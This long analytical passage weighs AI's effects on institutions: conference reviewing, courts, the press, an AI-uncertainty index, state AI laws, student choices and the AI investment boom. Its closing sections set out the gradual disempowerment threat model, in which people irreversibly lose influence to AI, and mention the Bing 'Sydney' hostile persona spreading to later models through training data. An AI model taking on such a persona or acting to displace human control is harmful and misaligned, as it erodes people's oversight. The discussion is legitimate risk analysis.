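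The clearest change in the rules has come in theoretical computer science, where researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Earlier editions of one of the most important, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), drew about 800 submissions. In November 2026, the public list for the 2027 edition showed 1,665. If each paper needs three reviews, the total has grown from about 2,400 reviews to almost 5,000. Some of this work is worthwhile, because AI also helps researchers solve real problems.

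The conference's programme committee said in *Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. In response, its experimental rules for 2027 limit each person to five submissions, make all submissions public with their authors' names, and require a video for each in which an author explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

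The economics of signalling helps explain the video. Suppose authors would each spend up to 200 hours to get a place at the conference, and anyone who can produce a good enough paper in less time submits one. With the invented figures below, only authors who understand their work submit before AI, but everyone submits once AI can write the paper. The video separates the two groups again, because authors who don't understand the work would have to learn it first.

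| Hours needed to produce a submission | Author who understands the work | Author who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 300 |
| With AI | 20 | 20 |
| With AI, plus a video | 25 | 270 |

This works only while the video is hard to fake. If AI could coach an author through a convincing ten-minute talk in 30 hours, the last figure would fall to 50 and everyone would submit again. A live interview would be harder to rehearse but would take more of the reviewers' time. Public submissions also deter careless papers, because the author's name is now publicly attached to a paper even if the committee rejects it.

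The STOC rules are good evidence of more work and weaker signals, but not as good evidence of lost stability. The committee announced what it wanted and why, so people submitting papers for 2027 know what is expected. But because the rules are experimental, a doctoral student who will look for a job in 2030 can't know whether the committee will still require the video or how much a paper will count for by then. On the other hand, a conference that rewrites its rules within a year has the flexibility that North called adaptive efficiency. Keeping the old rules would have been more stable formally, but reviewers might have been so overwhelmed that authors could no longer predict what they would accept.

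### The press

Hartzog and Silbey cite a news report that a new online article is about as likely to be written by AI as by a person. That figure covers the whole web, including advertising and advice pages, so it does not show that half of journalism is automated. But reporters and fact-checkers have to work among this material. Hartzog and Silbey also quote a rule of thumb that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much effort as producing it. If AI cuts the time needed to write a false article from an hour to a minute, and refuting it still takes ten hours, then refuting it takes 600 times as long as writing it. The ratio would be lower if AI also sped up the checking.

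Readers also have fewer ways to tell whether a story is true, because a made-up story can be as well written as a real one. They may respond by trusting only newspapers they already know, which would help established titles and make it harder to start new ones. Or they may decide that all news is equally doubtful, in which case each newspaper would gain less from reporting carefully.

Neither effect shows whether the rules of journalism have changed. A newspaper is predictable in the relevant sense if reporters still check claims with a second source and editors still publish corrections. Hartzog and Silbey fear that chatbots will teach readers to expect agreeable answers and to ignore reporting they would rather not hear, but they give no figures on how newsrooms behave. They also accept that cheap information was crowding out journalism before AI. Horwitz compares AI to the computer, which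 replaced typewriters and typesetting machines without destroying journalism. New York's typesetters went on strike against the computer but failed to stop it, and in Horwitz's account the strike helped to kill four newspapers. There is less evidence either way for the press than for the other three institutions.

### Whether AI could make law more predictable

Kolt sees AI systems taking on three roles in law. They can do things on their own that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a person did them. They may come to use contracts and courts for their own tasks. And they are starting to write, interpret and enforce the law. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had drafted, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to write regulations with AI.

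Several of Fuller's principles would be at risk if AI became much more capable than people. Systems that write at superhuman speed could change rules so often that nobody knew what the law was on a given day. They might write judgments that people cannot follow, or require precautions that people cannot take. Kolt thinks rules that adjusted to each person in real time would stop being law and become arbitrary power. Kolt also notes that AI might produce more consistent law, which would arguably strengthen the rule of law. The article does not estimate how likely either outcome is.

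There is experimental evidence that AI can judge consistently, including some that Kolt cites. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a mock appeal that researchers had earlier given to US federal judges. The judges were swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed and gave little weight to precedent. The model followed precedent and was little affected by sympathy, which would make its decisions easier for a litigant to predict. But other studies that Kolt cites found that language models are unreliable judges and that their readings of legal texts are unstable. A model that follows precedent in one experiment may still be hard to predict if rewording the question changes its answer.

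Consistency can also be a weakness. Most AI systems in law are likely to depend on a few models, so they would tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose judges wrongly decide 5% of eviction cases, each making different mistakes, and a single model would get only 2% wrong. Tenants would be better off on average. But if the model misread a clause that appears in thousands of leases, every court using it would make the same mistake, and an appeal court that used the same model might not notice. Kolt also worries about perfect enforcement, in which AI detects and punishes every minor offence. People would know exactly what to expect, but they could no longer challenge an unjust law by breaking it.

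The gains may be more immediate for people who just want to know where they stand legally. A tenant who has never seen the eviction rules cannot predict how a court will apply them, however stable they are. A chatbot that explains the rules correctly makes the law more predictable for that tenant, while one that invents a deadline makes it less so. Shah and Levy's data show that many more people are reaching court, but don't show how many of them understood their chances before they filed.

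Other scholars think agencies can get these benefits safely. Hartzog and Silbey quote a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to use AI in public administration only where a named person remains accountable and staff can check that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey reply that offices under pressure to save time and money will neglect such safeguards. They may be right about some offices, but their argument is about incentives and would apply to many other safeguards too.

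### How fast, and how much at once

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. Both took decades to transform economies, because people had to reorganise their work to benefit from them. Factories took about 40 years to reorganise after the first electric power stations opened. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators insist on caution.

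Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has since applied this argument to legal services. These are expensive partly because clients find it hard to judge a lawyer's quality, and partly because professional rules limit competition. Legal work is also often valuable only if it is better than the other side's, so if AI lets both sides write twice as much, each may pay for more work without improving its chances. Judges and lawyers would still have to read all of it. The newsletter concludes that AI will not make legal services cheaper unless the profession and the courts also reform.

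Surveys of employers and workers are consistent with this gradual change. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), Gallup reported that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

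The court figures show a much faster change. The share of complaints with AI-written text rose from 1% to 18% in about three years, because a person suing a bank does not need anyone's permission to use a chatbot. A court that wants to use AI may have to buy a system, train its staff and check that the results are lawful. Narayanan and Kapoor may therefore be right about how slowly institutions adopt AI, but their theory would still be little help in predicting how soon AI affects those institutions. Slow adoption could even add to the strain on courts if litigants use AI to write filings while clerks still read them without it.

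AI also reaches many institutions at once. Hartzog and Silbey say they could make similar arguments about medicine, public transport, families, religion and finance. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed whether the loss of skills from AI differs from the losses earlier technologies caused. AI's breadth is one reason to think it does. The power loom threatened weavers while people in other trades could carry on as before, but a new chatbot becomes available to litigants, students, researchers and reporters on the same day.

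But institutions can come under pressure together without changing their rules together. STOC has rewritten its rules, while federal courts still handle self-represented cases much as they did. Simultaneous changes also do not always do extra damage. In the earlier backlog example, they did so only when institutions relied on the same people to put things right, as universities and research do. Suppose a professor used to spend six hours a week marking and four reviewing papers, and has no more time to give. If AI increases both workloads by half, the professor falls five hours further behind every week, and students and authors both wait longer.

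Judges and newspaper editors have little to do with that backlog, so most of the strain on courts and the press should add to the strain on universities rather than multiply it. If these institutions all come to rely on the same few AI models, they will become more closely connected, and a fault in one model could disrupt a court, a university and a newspaper in the same week.

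## How much uncertainty AI has added to the economy

Nobody can directly count people's doubts about what AI will do to their wages, jobs and laws, but researchers have started to estimate them from newspapers, share prices and students' choices. These doubts could do damage because a student or a firm can abandon a plan years before any rule changes.

### An index built from news about AI

In *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty* (2026), Juan Reyes, a doctoral researcher at King's College London, adapted the newspaper method that Baker, Bloom and Davis had used to measure policy uncertainty. Reyes began with about 34,000 articles that the news database Factiva had tagged as about AI, and kept those from 20 newspapers and news agencies in the United States, Britain and Europe. An article counts towards the AI Uncertainty index if it contains at least one AI term, such as "machine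 learning", one economic term, such as "growth", and one uncertainty term, such as "risk". Reyes set the index's average for 2016 to 2022 at 100.

The index jumped in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. It jumped again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap rival to American models and shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, fell sharply.

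The AI terms include "amazon", "apple" and "meta", which also appear in articles unrelated to AI, but the terms only select among articles that Factiva has already tagged as being about AI. The other two lists are a bigger problem. An AI article that mentions "jobs" and "risk" qualifies even if the risk is to someone's personal data. In an appendix, Reyes describes the same index with longer lists that add common words such as "work", "market" and "concern". Reyes read 120 articles, but only to check that the software had separated them correctly and recorded their details, whereas students judged what thousands of articles meant for the policy index.

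The AI index is only weakly correlated with other measures of uncertainty. Its correlation is 0.2 with the policy uncertainty index, −0.1 with the VIX and −0.2 with a measure of how hard the economy is to forecast. Those three have correlations of at least 0.4 with each other. In early 2020 the pandemic raised all three but barely moved the AI index. Reyes concludes that the AI index captures a separate kind of uncertainty. But an index that only measured how much newspapers wrote about AI would also have barely moved during the pandemic and risen after ChatGPT was released.

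Reyes's own figures support that less flattering reading. A second index, which counts economic news about AI whether or not it mentions uncertainty, accounts for 99% of the movement in the first.

### Separating doubt from good news

A new AI model can raise both hopes of higher profits and fears about jobs. Reyes treated the 5% of months with the highest index values as shocks and found that share prices rose by about 0.6%, which suggests that those months included plenty of good news.

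To isolate the doubt, Reyes used the second index to predict the first:

predicted uncertainty index = 4.68 + 0.93 × index of all economic news about AI.

If general coverage is at 1,000, ten times its earlier average, the formula predicts an uncertainty index of about 935. If the index is actually 1,000, Reyes treats the extra 65 points as a sign that the coverage has become unusually doubtful. These gaps serve as an instrument, a variable that should be related to doubt about AI but not to any other shock that hits the economy that month. They barely pass the usual test of instrument strength, with a score of 10.3 against a threshold of 10.

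Reyes's *Uncertainty* (August 2026) revised the method to use the gaps only in months with a separately dated AI event, such as a model release or a new regulation. The table shows the estimated US response to a typical surprise rise in uncertainty about AI.

| Measure | February 2026 estimate | August 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Fall 1.1% and remain lower for three years | Fall 0.3%, then recover |
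| Hours worked | Fall almost 0.2%, recover after about ten months | Fall almost 0.2%, recover after about ten months |
| Hourly wages | Fall 0.1%, then almost 0.2%, with no recovery within three years | Fall 0.1%, with no recovery in the period studied |
| Employment | Falls 0.1%, which could be chance | Almost unchanged |
| Industrial production | Falls 0.2%, then recovers | Falls slightly, then recovers |

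For someone who works 34 hours a week at $30 an hour, hours fall by about four minutes a week and wages by three to six cents an hour. The estimated effect on share prices shrank by almost three-quarters when the method changed, so it is the least reliable of the three.

The estimate for hours has the best support. In Reyes's February tests, the gaps were significantly related to surprises in hours worked but not to surprises in share prices, wages, employment or production. The published margins of error are also narrow, because they are designed to contain the true value 68% of the time rather than the usual 95%.

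The lasting fall in wages is harder to believe. Until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the gaps were small and steady, so most of the useful variation comes from the 30 months before the data end in April 2025. That is too short to observe the shocks' effects for three full years, so the model has to extrapolate. Over the same months, American inflation fell from its post-pandemic peak and the Federal Reserve raised and then cut interest rates. The model includes neither inflation nor interest rates, so its estimate of AI's effect on wages may include some of theirs. That would help explain why such small shocks appear to account for 22% of the unpredictable movement in wages over two years.

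Reyes suggests that employers keep their staff because hiring and training are expensive, while the threat of automation makes it harder for workers to bargain for higher pay. If so, wages should fall most in the industries where AI can do the most work. The February paper found roughly the opposite six months after a shock. Across eight industries, the correlation between exposure to AI and the change in wages was 0.79, with wages rising in finance and falling in manufacturing. Finance may have cut its lower-paid jobs, which would raise its average wage. If job cuts can raise the average by that much, average wages are a poor measure of workers' bargaining power.

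The small response of employment fits the theory of waiting. Reyes argues that an election ends the uncertainty it creates, whereas each advance in AI raises new questions. Firms have little reason to wait for news that will not settle anything, as in the example of the court that needs twelve years to rule. But the study does not include business investment, which is the decision the theory describes best.

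The index also doesn't isolate doubt about institutions. An article about whether a cheap Chinese model will hurt Nvidia counts as much as one about whether courts will hold hospitals liable for AI's mistakes. A narrower index could count only articles that contain a word such as "court", "licence", "degree" or "liability". Reyes has posted a version of the index online, built from articles retrieved in January 2026. But both analyses stop in April 2025, before the much more capable models of 2026.

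### When the rules about AI keep changing

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. According to a timeline in the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey, Trump signed an order on 23 January to remove barriers to American AI. Ten days later, the first measures of the European Union's AI Act took effect. Companies selling AI in both places saw US rules loosen as EU rules tightened.

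American states have since passed their own laws covering the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe three of these laws.

| Law | In force from | Notable duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
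| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

These differences make the laws more expensive to follow but not much harder to predict. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines, and the dates in both laws were announced in advance. New York's law applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most companies won't have to comply with it.

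Whether state AI laws will survive is less certain. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. New York still opened registration for developers in 2026. This resembles the annual vote on tariffs on Chinese goods, when the rules hardly changed but could have disappeared at any time.

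Unlike the Chinese exporters, AI developers would mostly gain if the threat came true, because they would have fewer legal obligations. Waiting is worthwhile only when there could be bad news, so they have little reason to postpone a new model. An accounting firm deciding whether to train 50 AI auditors for Illinois has much more reason to wait, because it could lose the whole investment if a court struck the law down.

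Postponing a rule can also penalise the firms that prepared for it. In November 2025, Air Street Press, an investor's newsletter, noted reports that the EU was considering a pause on parts of the AI Act, many of whose duties were due to begin nine months later. The European Commission proposed a delay later that month. The delay would give more time to companies that had done nothing, while those that had already hired compliance staff would have spent money early. Both groups may doubt the published dates of future rules.

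Share prices offer some evidence that investors care about these rules. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 into four kinds of news about AI risk. Only one kind was reliably related to returns. Shen's label for it is "misinformation", but its peaks mostly coincide with new laws, executive orders and voluntary safety commitments. Shares that tended to rise with this news earned about half a percentage point more a month than shares that tended to fall with it, after adjusting for other common risks.

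Shen thinks such news makes AI policy clearer, and that investors want a higher return for holding shares that do badly when policy is unclear. Firms that were more sensitive to the news also invested more, as one would expect if they had more to lose from unclear rules. But Reyes treats the October 2023 executive order as a source of uncertainty, whereas Shen counts American executive orders among the events that reduce it. An order can do both if it settles what the government wants but leaves open how officials will enforce it. Shen found the same pattern in the years before ChatGPT, when there were far fewer AI laws to be unsure about, so clearer policy may not explain the pattern.

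### Learning a skill that AI may replace

Degrees and apprenticeships are among the longest commitments people make, and someone who has learned an unwanted skill cannot sell it to someone else. Anticipatory disinvestment is the idea that people stop learning skills because they expect AI to replace those skills, perhaps long before it can.

Suppose a course costs 100 in fees and lost earnings and adds 20 a year to a graduate's pay, starting a year later. For someone who discounts future money at 10% a year, the extra pay is worth 200 if it lasts forever. If AI has a 5% chance each year of making the skill worthless, the extra pay is worth 127, and the course is still a good investment. If that chance is 10%, the extra pay is worth 90, which is less than the course costs. The break-even chance is about 8% a year.

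A student who judges those odds correctly and chooses another subject is not making a mistake. But society loses if many students overestimate the odds, or if other people would have benefited from what they would have learned. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who fixes a rare bug and explains the solution on a public forum. The engineer benefits mainly from the fix, but the explanation also helps strangers. If AI supplies the fix, the engineer learns less and has nothing to post. Because other people benefit from it, some learning resembles a public good, and people may give it up too readily even if their forecasts are accurate.

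Computing is the obvious subject to check for this behaviour. The number of undergraduates studying it at four-year American colleges fell by 8.1% in autumn 2025, from 659,700 to 606,100, according to The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. The article also describes the economist Jacob Light's data from 1,019 colleges, in which computing's share of enrolment fell for the first time in about two decades. By spring 2026 the number of computing undergraduates was 8.4% lower than a year earlier, Fortune (2026) reported. Total college enrolment rose by 1% in autumn 2025, according to the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects the national figures, so students were not turning away from college in general.

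Students may have been reacting to job losses that had already happened rather than to predictions about AI. The Stanford HAI report found that employment among software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% since 2024. Michigan Public (2026) gives another cause, a fall in the number of international students after the US government restricted visas, which affected master's programmes most.

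Surveys show that AI plays some part in what students choose to study. In 2025 Gallup asked about 3,800 American students whether AI had already led them to change their major, and 16% said it had. In a survey cited by Fortune in June 2026, about 42% of bachelor's students had at least reconsidered their choice. Gallup's respondents were volunteers from an online panel, and people are not always good at explaining their own decisions. Younger students seemed less affected. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) found that generative AI had little influence on whether high-school students chose to study computing.

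Students can change subject without giving up on learning. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Northwestern University was adding a degree in AI and trying to hire three more computer science professors. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that worried students at another university were learning to use AI tools and felt pressure to take AI courses or go to graduate school. On this evidence, students are moving their effort towards skills they expect to last, and some plan to study for longer.

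Schools can make the opposite mistake and train too many people in skills that are losing value. Some of the skills that AI makes easiest to teach may be those that employers will soon need least. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models how this happens when education planners notice the improvement in teaching but underestimate the fall in demand.

Employers may have more reason than students to stop investing in skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a worker who is less accurate than the AI and improves only by continuing to do the work. The firm loses some output now by letting that worker practise, and benefits later only if the AI fails and someone has to take over. As AI becomes more reliable, the firm has less reason to give up that output. The worker might also leave and take the skill to a competitor.

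There is less evidence that employers are acting on their expectations about hiring. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told a random group of German tax advisory firms how much of their work machines could do. The firms changed their beliefs and became more interested in using AI, but they advertised as many jobs as before over the following months. In a survey of managers, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that 41.9% of firms with a sustained fall in revenue expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 28.5% of other firms. Some managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway because sales were weak.

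It is harder to tell whether people also save more. The nurse with an uncertain licence would have good reason to build up her savings before opening a café. Reyes mentions such precautionary saving as one way that uncertainty can slow an economy, but the study doesn't measure saving or household spending. Researchers could test the idea by comparing the savings of people whose jobs are more and less exposed to AI, before and after a new model appears. They would need to adjust for income, because exposed workers often earn more and so can save more in any year.

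### A boom during record uncertainty

Companies around the world more than doubled their investment in AI in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, in the same year that policy uncertainty reached a record. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US output by about 0.3%. The gain is small relative to the spending because most of the money pays for imports. Investment in a data centre is expensive to reverse, since the owner cannot easily use the building for anything else. The boom therefore suggests that policy uncertainty does not always stop this kind of spending.

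The uncertainty may have been less serious than it looked, with analysts writing about it more while the economy became easier to forecast. The IMF reported that its World Uncertainty Index, which counts words in analysts' reports, doubled between January and November 2025. Another measure uses statistical forecasts to estimate how unpredictable the economy is. In Ludvigson's *Uncertainty Data*, that measure fell by 4.4% between June and December 2025, and its equivalent for financial markets fell by 6.3%.

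Competition is a better explanation, because a firm that waits may lose the market to a rival. In the earlier example of the plant awaiting a court ruling, the firm should wait unless a rival has at least a 63% chance of taking the market in the meantime. If a good ruling would bring in 26 a year instead of 16, the firm has much more to lose and should build if that chance is above about 18%. AI companies expect very large profits and have several capable rivals, so they may be right to build quickly even if they are as unsure about policy as everyone else.

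AI companies may also be less uncertain than other businesses, at least in the United States. The federal government has changed tariffs repeatedly, but it has also encouraged AI companies by removing restrictions on AI. A clothing manufacturer has to deal with the changing tariffs without that encouragement.

The boom therefore shows that unpredictable policy does not stop all large, irreversible investments. Other firms may still be waiting, and spending on AI may have hidden the loss that Oxford Economics estimated for the United States. But the boom itself could also have held other firms back, because data centres compete with factories for electricity, builders and loans. A manufacturer with no doubts about policy might cancel a project because it had become too expensive. Comparing AI companies with other firms cannot separate these causes. A better test would compare manufacturers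 that pay similar prices for power and credit but face different levels of uncertainty about tariffs.

By the end of 2026 the boom looked less secure. 24/7 Wall St. reported that shares in chip companies lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026) reported that investors were worried about the cost of finance, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The last of these worries is ordinary policy uncertainty, which had not seemed to affect the sector before.

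Much of the building also depends on debt. The largest cloud computing companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If AI companies are each other's customers, lenders and shareholders, one company's failure could hurt many others.

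The companies making these bets are also unusually able to survive a mistake. A cloud company can write off an unwanted data centre and still earn money from its other businesses, while a student can train for only one or two professions. Heavy spending by a few rich companies is therefore weak evidence about whether a 19-year-old will start six years of pharmacy training.

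## Gradual disempowerment and institutions that last without serving people

An institution can become more predictable and less useful to people at the same time. If an AI system settled every tenancy dispute in the landlord's favour, tenants would know exactly what to expect. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis predicts losses of this kind, with people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation in them.

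### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why markets and governments provide much of what people want. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Markets and governments also depend on human labour and thought. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters even more than voting, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

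In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Cafés serve people coffee because people have money, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does the work instead, people earn less and control a smaller share of spending. Companies cannot easily hold back, because one that waits for human approval of each decision may lose to a competitor that does not. If people expect this change and invest less in human skills, it could happen faster. Output could grow rapidly throughout, even as more of it went to running AI and less to things people want.

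Culture has a similar safeguard. A ruinous belief has always needed people to spread it, and communities that adopted one tended to fail, and the belief died out with them. AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas without people. A small early example was "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, and those conversations became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce the same personality in models from other companies.

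Kulveit and colleagues think governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. A state that taxed AI companies instead of wages would have less reason to do either. It could also replace police officers and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, with machines that do not. If AI drafted and interpreted the law too, people might need AI just to understand it.

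The connections that might let healthy institutions correct failing ones can also spread harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from AI could do the same. People could lose influence without anyone planning it, even if each AI system did what its owner asked. In the milder version of the hypothesis, people live well but have little say. In the harsher one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues believe the loss of influence could become irreversible and might end in human extinction.

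### Moving the burden to the state

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to replace people's lost wages would shift the problem from the economy to the state. Most governments now rely on taxes on people's earnings. Under redistribution, people would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their work, which would give the government economic power over them.

A family that loses its savings can start again if its members still earn wages, but not if it lives on a state payment. Redistribution would therefore solve the money problem only if the state kept serving people when it had less reason to.

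The same difficulty affects other remedies. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content also gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control of the government would limit that power, but it would also leave the government more exposed to any influence AI had on voters' opinions. Redistribution could still work despite these difficulties, but it needs a state that people can hold to its promises.

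### Stable rules and responsive rules

The claim that AI depletes institutional stability is about whether people can predict the rules, while Kulveit and colleagues' claim is about whom the rules serve. Either can be true without the other, as some of the earlier examples show.

| | Rules that serve the people under them | Rules that fail the people under them |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to predict | US tax thresholds that rise with inflation by a published formula | Apartheid law in South Africa |
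| Hard to predict | A sound new law that courts have not yet interpreted | The Dutch system that falsely accused parents of benefit fraud |

Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that could belong in the top right of this table. It has less crime, less petty corruption and more efficient public services than today's states. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. The police can stop a protest before it starts.

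A baker in such a country could still sign a ten-year lease and expect a court to enforce it. Businesses might invest heavily, and newspapers might run few articles about policy uncertainty, since few people would doubt what the government would do. Every measure used so far could indicate stability while people lost the ability to change a rule that harmed them. This country would have kept its institutions by North's definition but lost them by Hartzog and Silbey's, which requires institutions to promote human flourishing.

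Dubai already has something similar on a small scale. Its special commercial courts give foreign investors dependable rules in a country where most residents cannot vote.

### When good rules may not last

Both claims apply when people depend on a rule they can no longer defend. Suppose a law gives everyone a yearly payment from taxes on AI, and the chance each year that the government will permanently abolish it rises from 1% to 10%. At a 10% discount rate, the right to the payment loses nearly half its value, even though the law hasn't changed and the government has paid every instalment. A skill loses value in the same way when AI becomes more likely to replace it.

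AI might make a government more likely to break its promises by reducing what it would lose. Suppose a government could gain 50 by breaking a promise to its citizens, who would then work less and pay 10 a year less in tax. At a 10% discount rate, the lost tax is worth 100 today, so the government keeps its word. If AI takes over so much of the work that citizens could withhold only 4 a year, the loss is worth 40, and the government does better to break the promise, even if the constitution hasn't changed.

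England after 1688 shows the same mechanism working in people's favour. Cox calculated that Parliament could threaten to withhold most of William and Mary's income but very little of James II's. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would depend on its citizens for money about as little as James II depended on Parliament. But the AI companies could still threaten to withhold their taxes, so the rules that mattered to them would probably remain dependable. Stability would be less of a public good, because people without influence would no longer share in it.

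Institutions may also lose the ability to correct each other. Suppose courts stop 80% of unlawful government orders, and the press exposes 80% of those the courts miss. Then 4% get past both. If the courts stop only 60%, the press still catches most of the rest, and 8% get past both. If both rates fall to 60%, 16% do. If, at those lower rates, the courts and the press also come to rely on the same AI model and miss the same orders, 40% do. As in the earlier model of trust and controversy, changes that a society could absorb one at a time may be dangerous together.

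### Fewer people in charge

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) arrived at a similar concern by asking which jobs AI will replace. He distinguishes networkers, who worked from home during the pandemic by exchanging text, data and images, from caretakers, who had to go out to look after things in person. Many networkers help run large organisations, and in principle AI can learn any job done entirely over the internet.

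Earlier technologies did roughly the reverse. Motors replaced muscle, while the telegraph and its successors carried information that people still had to process. In the twentieth century, a growing share of people therefore worked in the networks that make decisions for large organisations. Myerson thinks this large, literate middle class may have helped democracy to spread. AI could shrink it by making administration cheaper, so that fewer people direct larger organisations.

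In a simple hierarchy where each manager supervises ten people, an organisation with 10,000 front-line staff needs 1,111 managers. If AI let each manager supervise a hundred, it would need only 101. That would save money, but it would also remove about a thousand people who might have questioned an order or told a journalist about it.

Myerson warns that this concentration of power could undermine political institutions unless people strengthen those institutions' local foundations. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) argues that these foundations matter because people everywhere live within some local structure, so national leaders always build a state on top of communities that may already have their own leaders. A town council with real powers and its own income could presumably give people a base from which to oppose a national government that no longer needed them, but a council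 that lived on national grants would depend on that government as much as a family living on state payments.

Myerson calls all current predictions about AI's social effects, including these, informed speculation. The link between office work and democracy is especially uncertain, because schooling, incomes and the number of democracies all rose over the same period.

### The comparison with oil states

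No state has yet run without human labour, so Kulveit and colleagues rely on the nearest existing case, the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. Citizens who pay little tax participate less in politics, and the government can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

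This evidence is thin, since Kulveit and colleagues support the comparison with a single 1987 book about the Arab world. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax AI use, repeats the comparison and adds that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments have long provided free schooling and health care. Both governments spend heavily on citizens without needing to tax them, which fits the milder version of the hypothesis better than the harsher one.

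Oil may also entrench whatever kind of government a country already has. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it still is one. Political scientists comparing countries have often found that oil-rich ones are less democratic, but some who followed the same countries over many decades found no such effect. If oil mostly preserves existing regimes, the analogy to AI is much less worrying for countries that are democracies when AI arrives.

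But even the richest oil state needs people to staff its police, army and ministries. AI might remove that need too, which would make the danger greater than it is in oil states. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but it is no basis for estimating how strong the effect would be.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any in which a loss provokes resistance. Jedlička wants such scenarios to describe how people interpret AI, organise for or against it, and change its course.

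English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on AI. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may help them organise. People may also act before AI becomes powerful enough to replace them. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of such AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

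Countries also differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' fear that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". Their partial answer is that countries that hold AI back may fall behind economically, leaving the most power with states whose people have the least influence.

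The historical cases are weaker support than they first appear, because the machine-breakers did not stop mechanization. Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often brief, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt. Jedlička argues persuasively that a smooth decline is unlikely, but does not estimate how often resistance would succeed.

If people resist AI, they may keep more influence, but strikes, revolts and policy reversals would make institutions less stable and their rules harder to predict. Without that resistance, the rules may stay predictable while serving people less and less.

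### Whether voters and owners would act

Another objection is that the people with the most to lose would notice and act. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, points out that even if wages disappear, people will still own companies and receive their profits. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earned for themselves. Only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies, and if AI reliably did what they intended, it could warn them that they were losing control and help them cooperate. A gradual problem would also leave time to respond.

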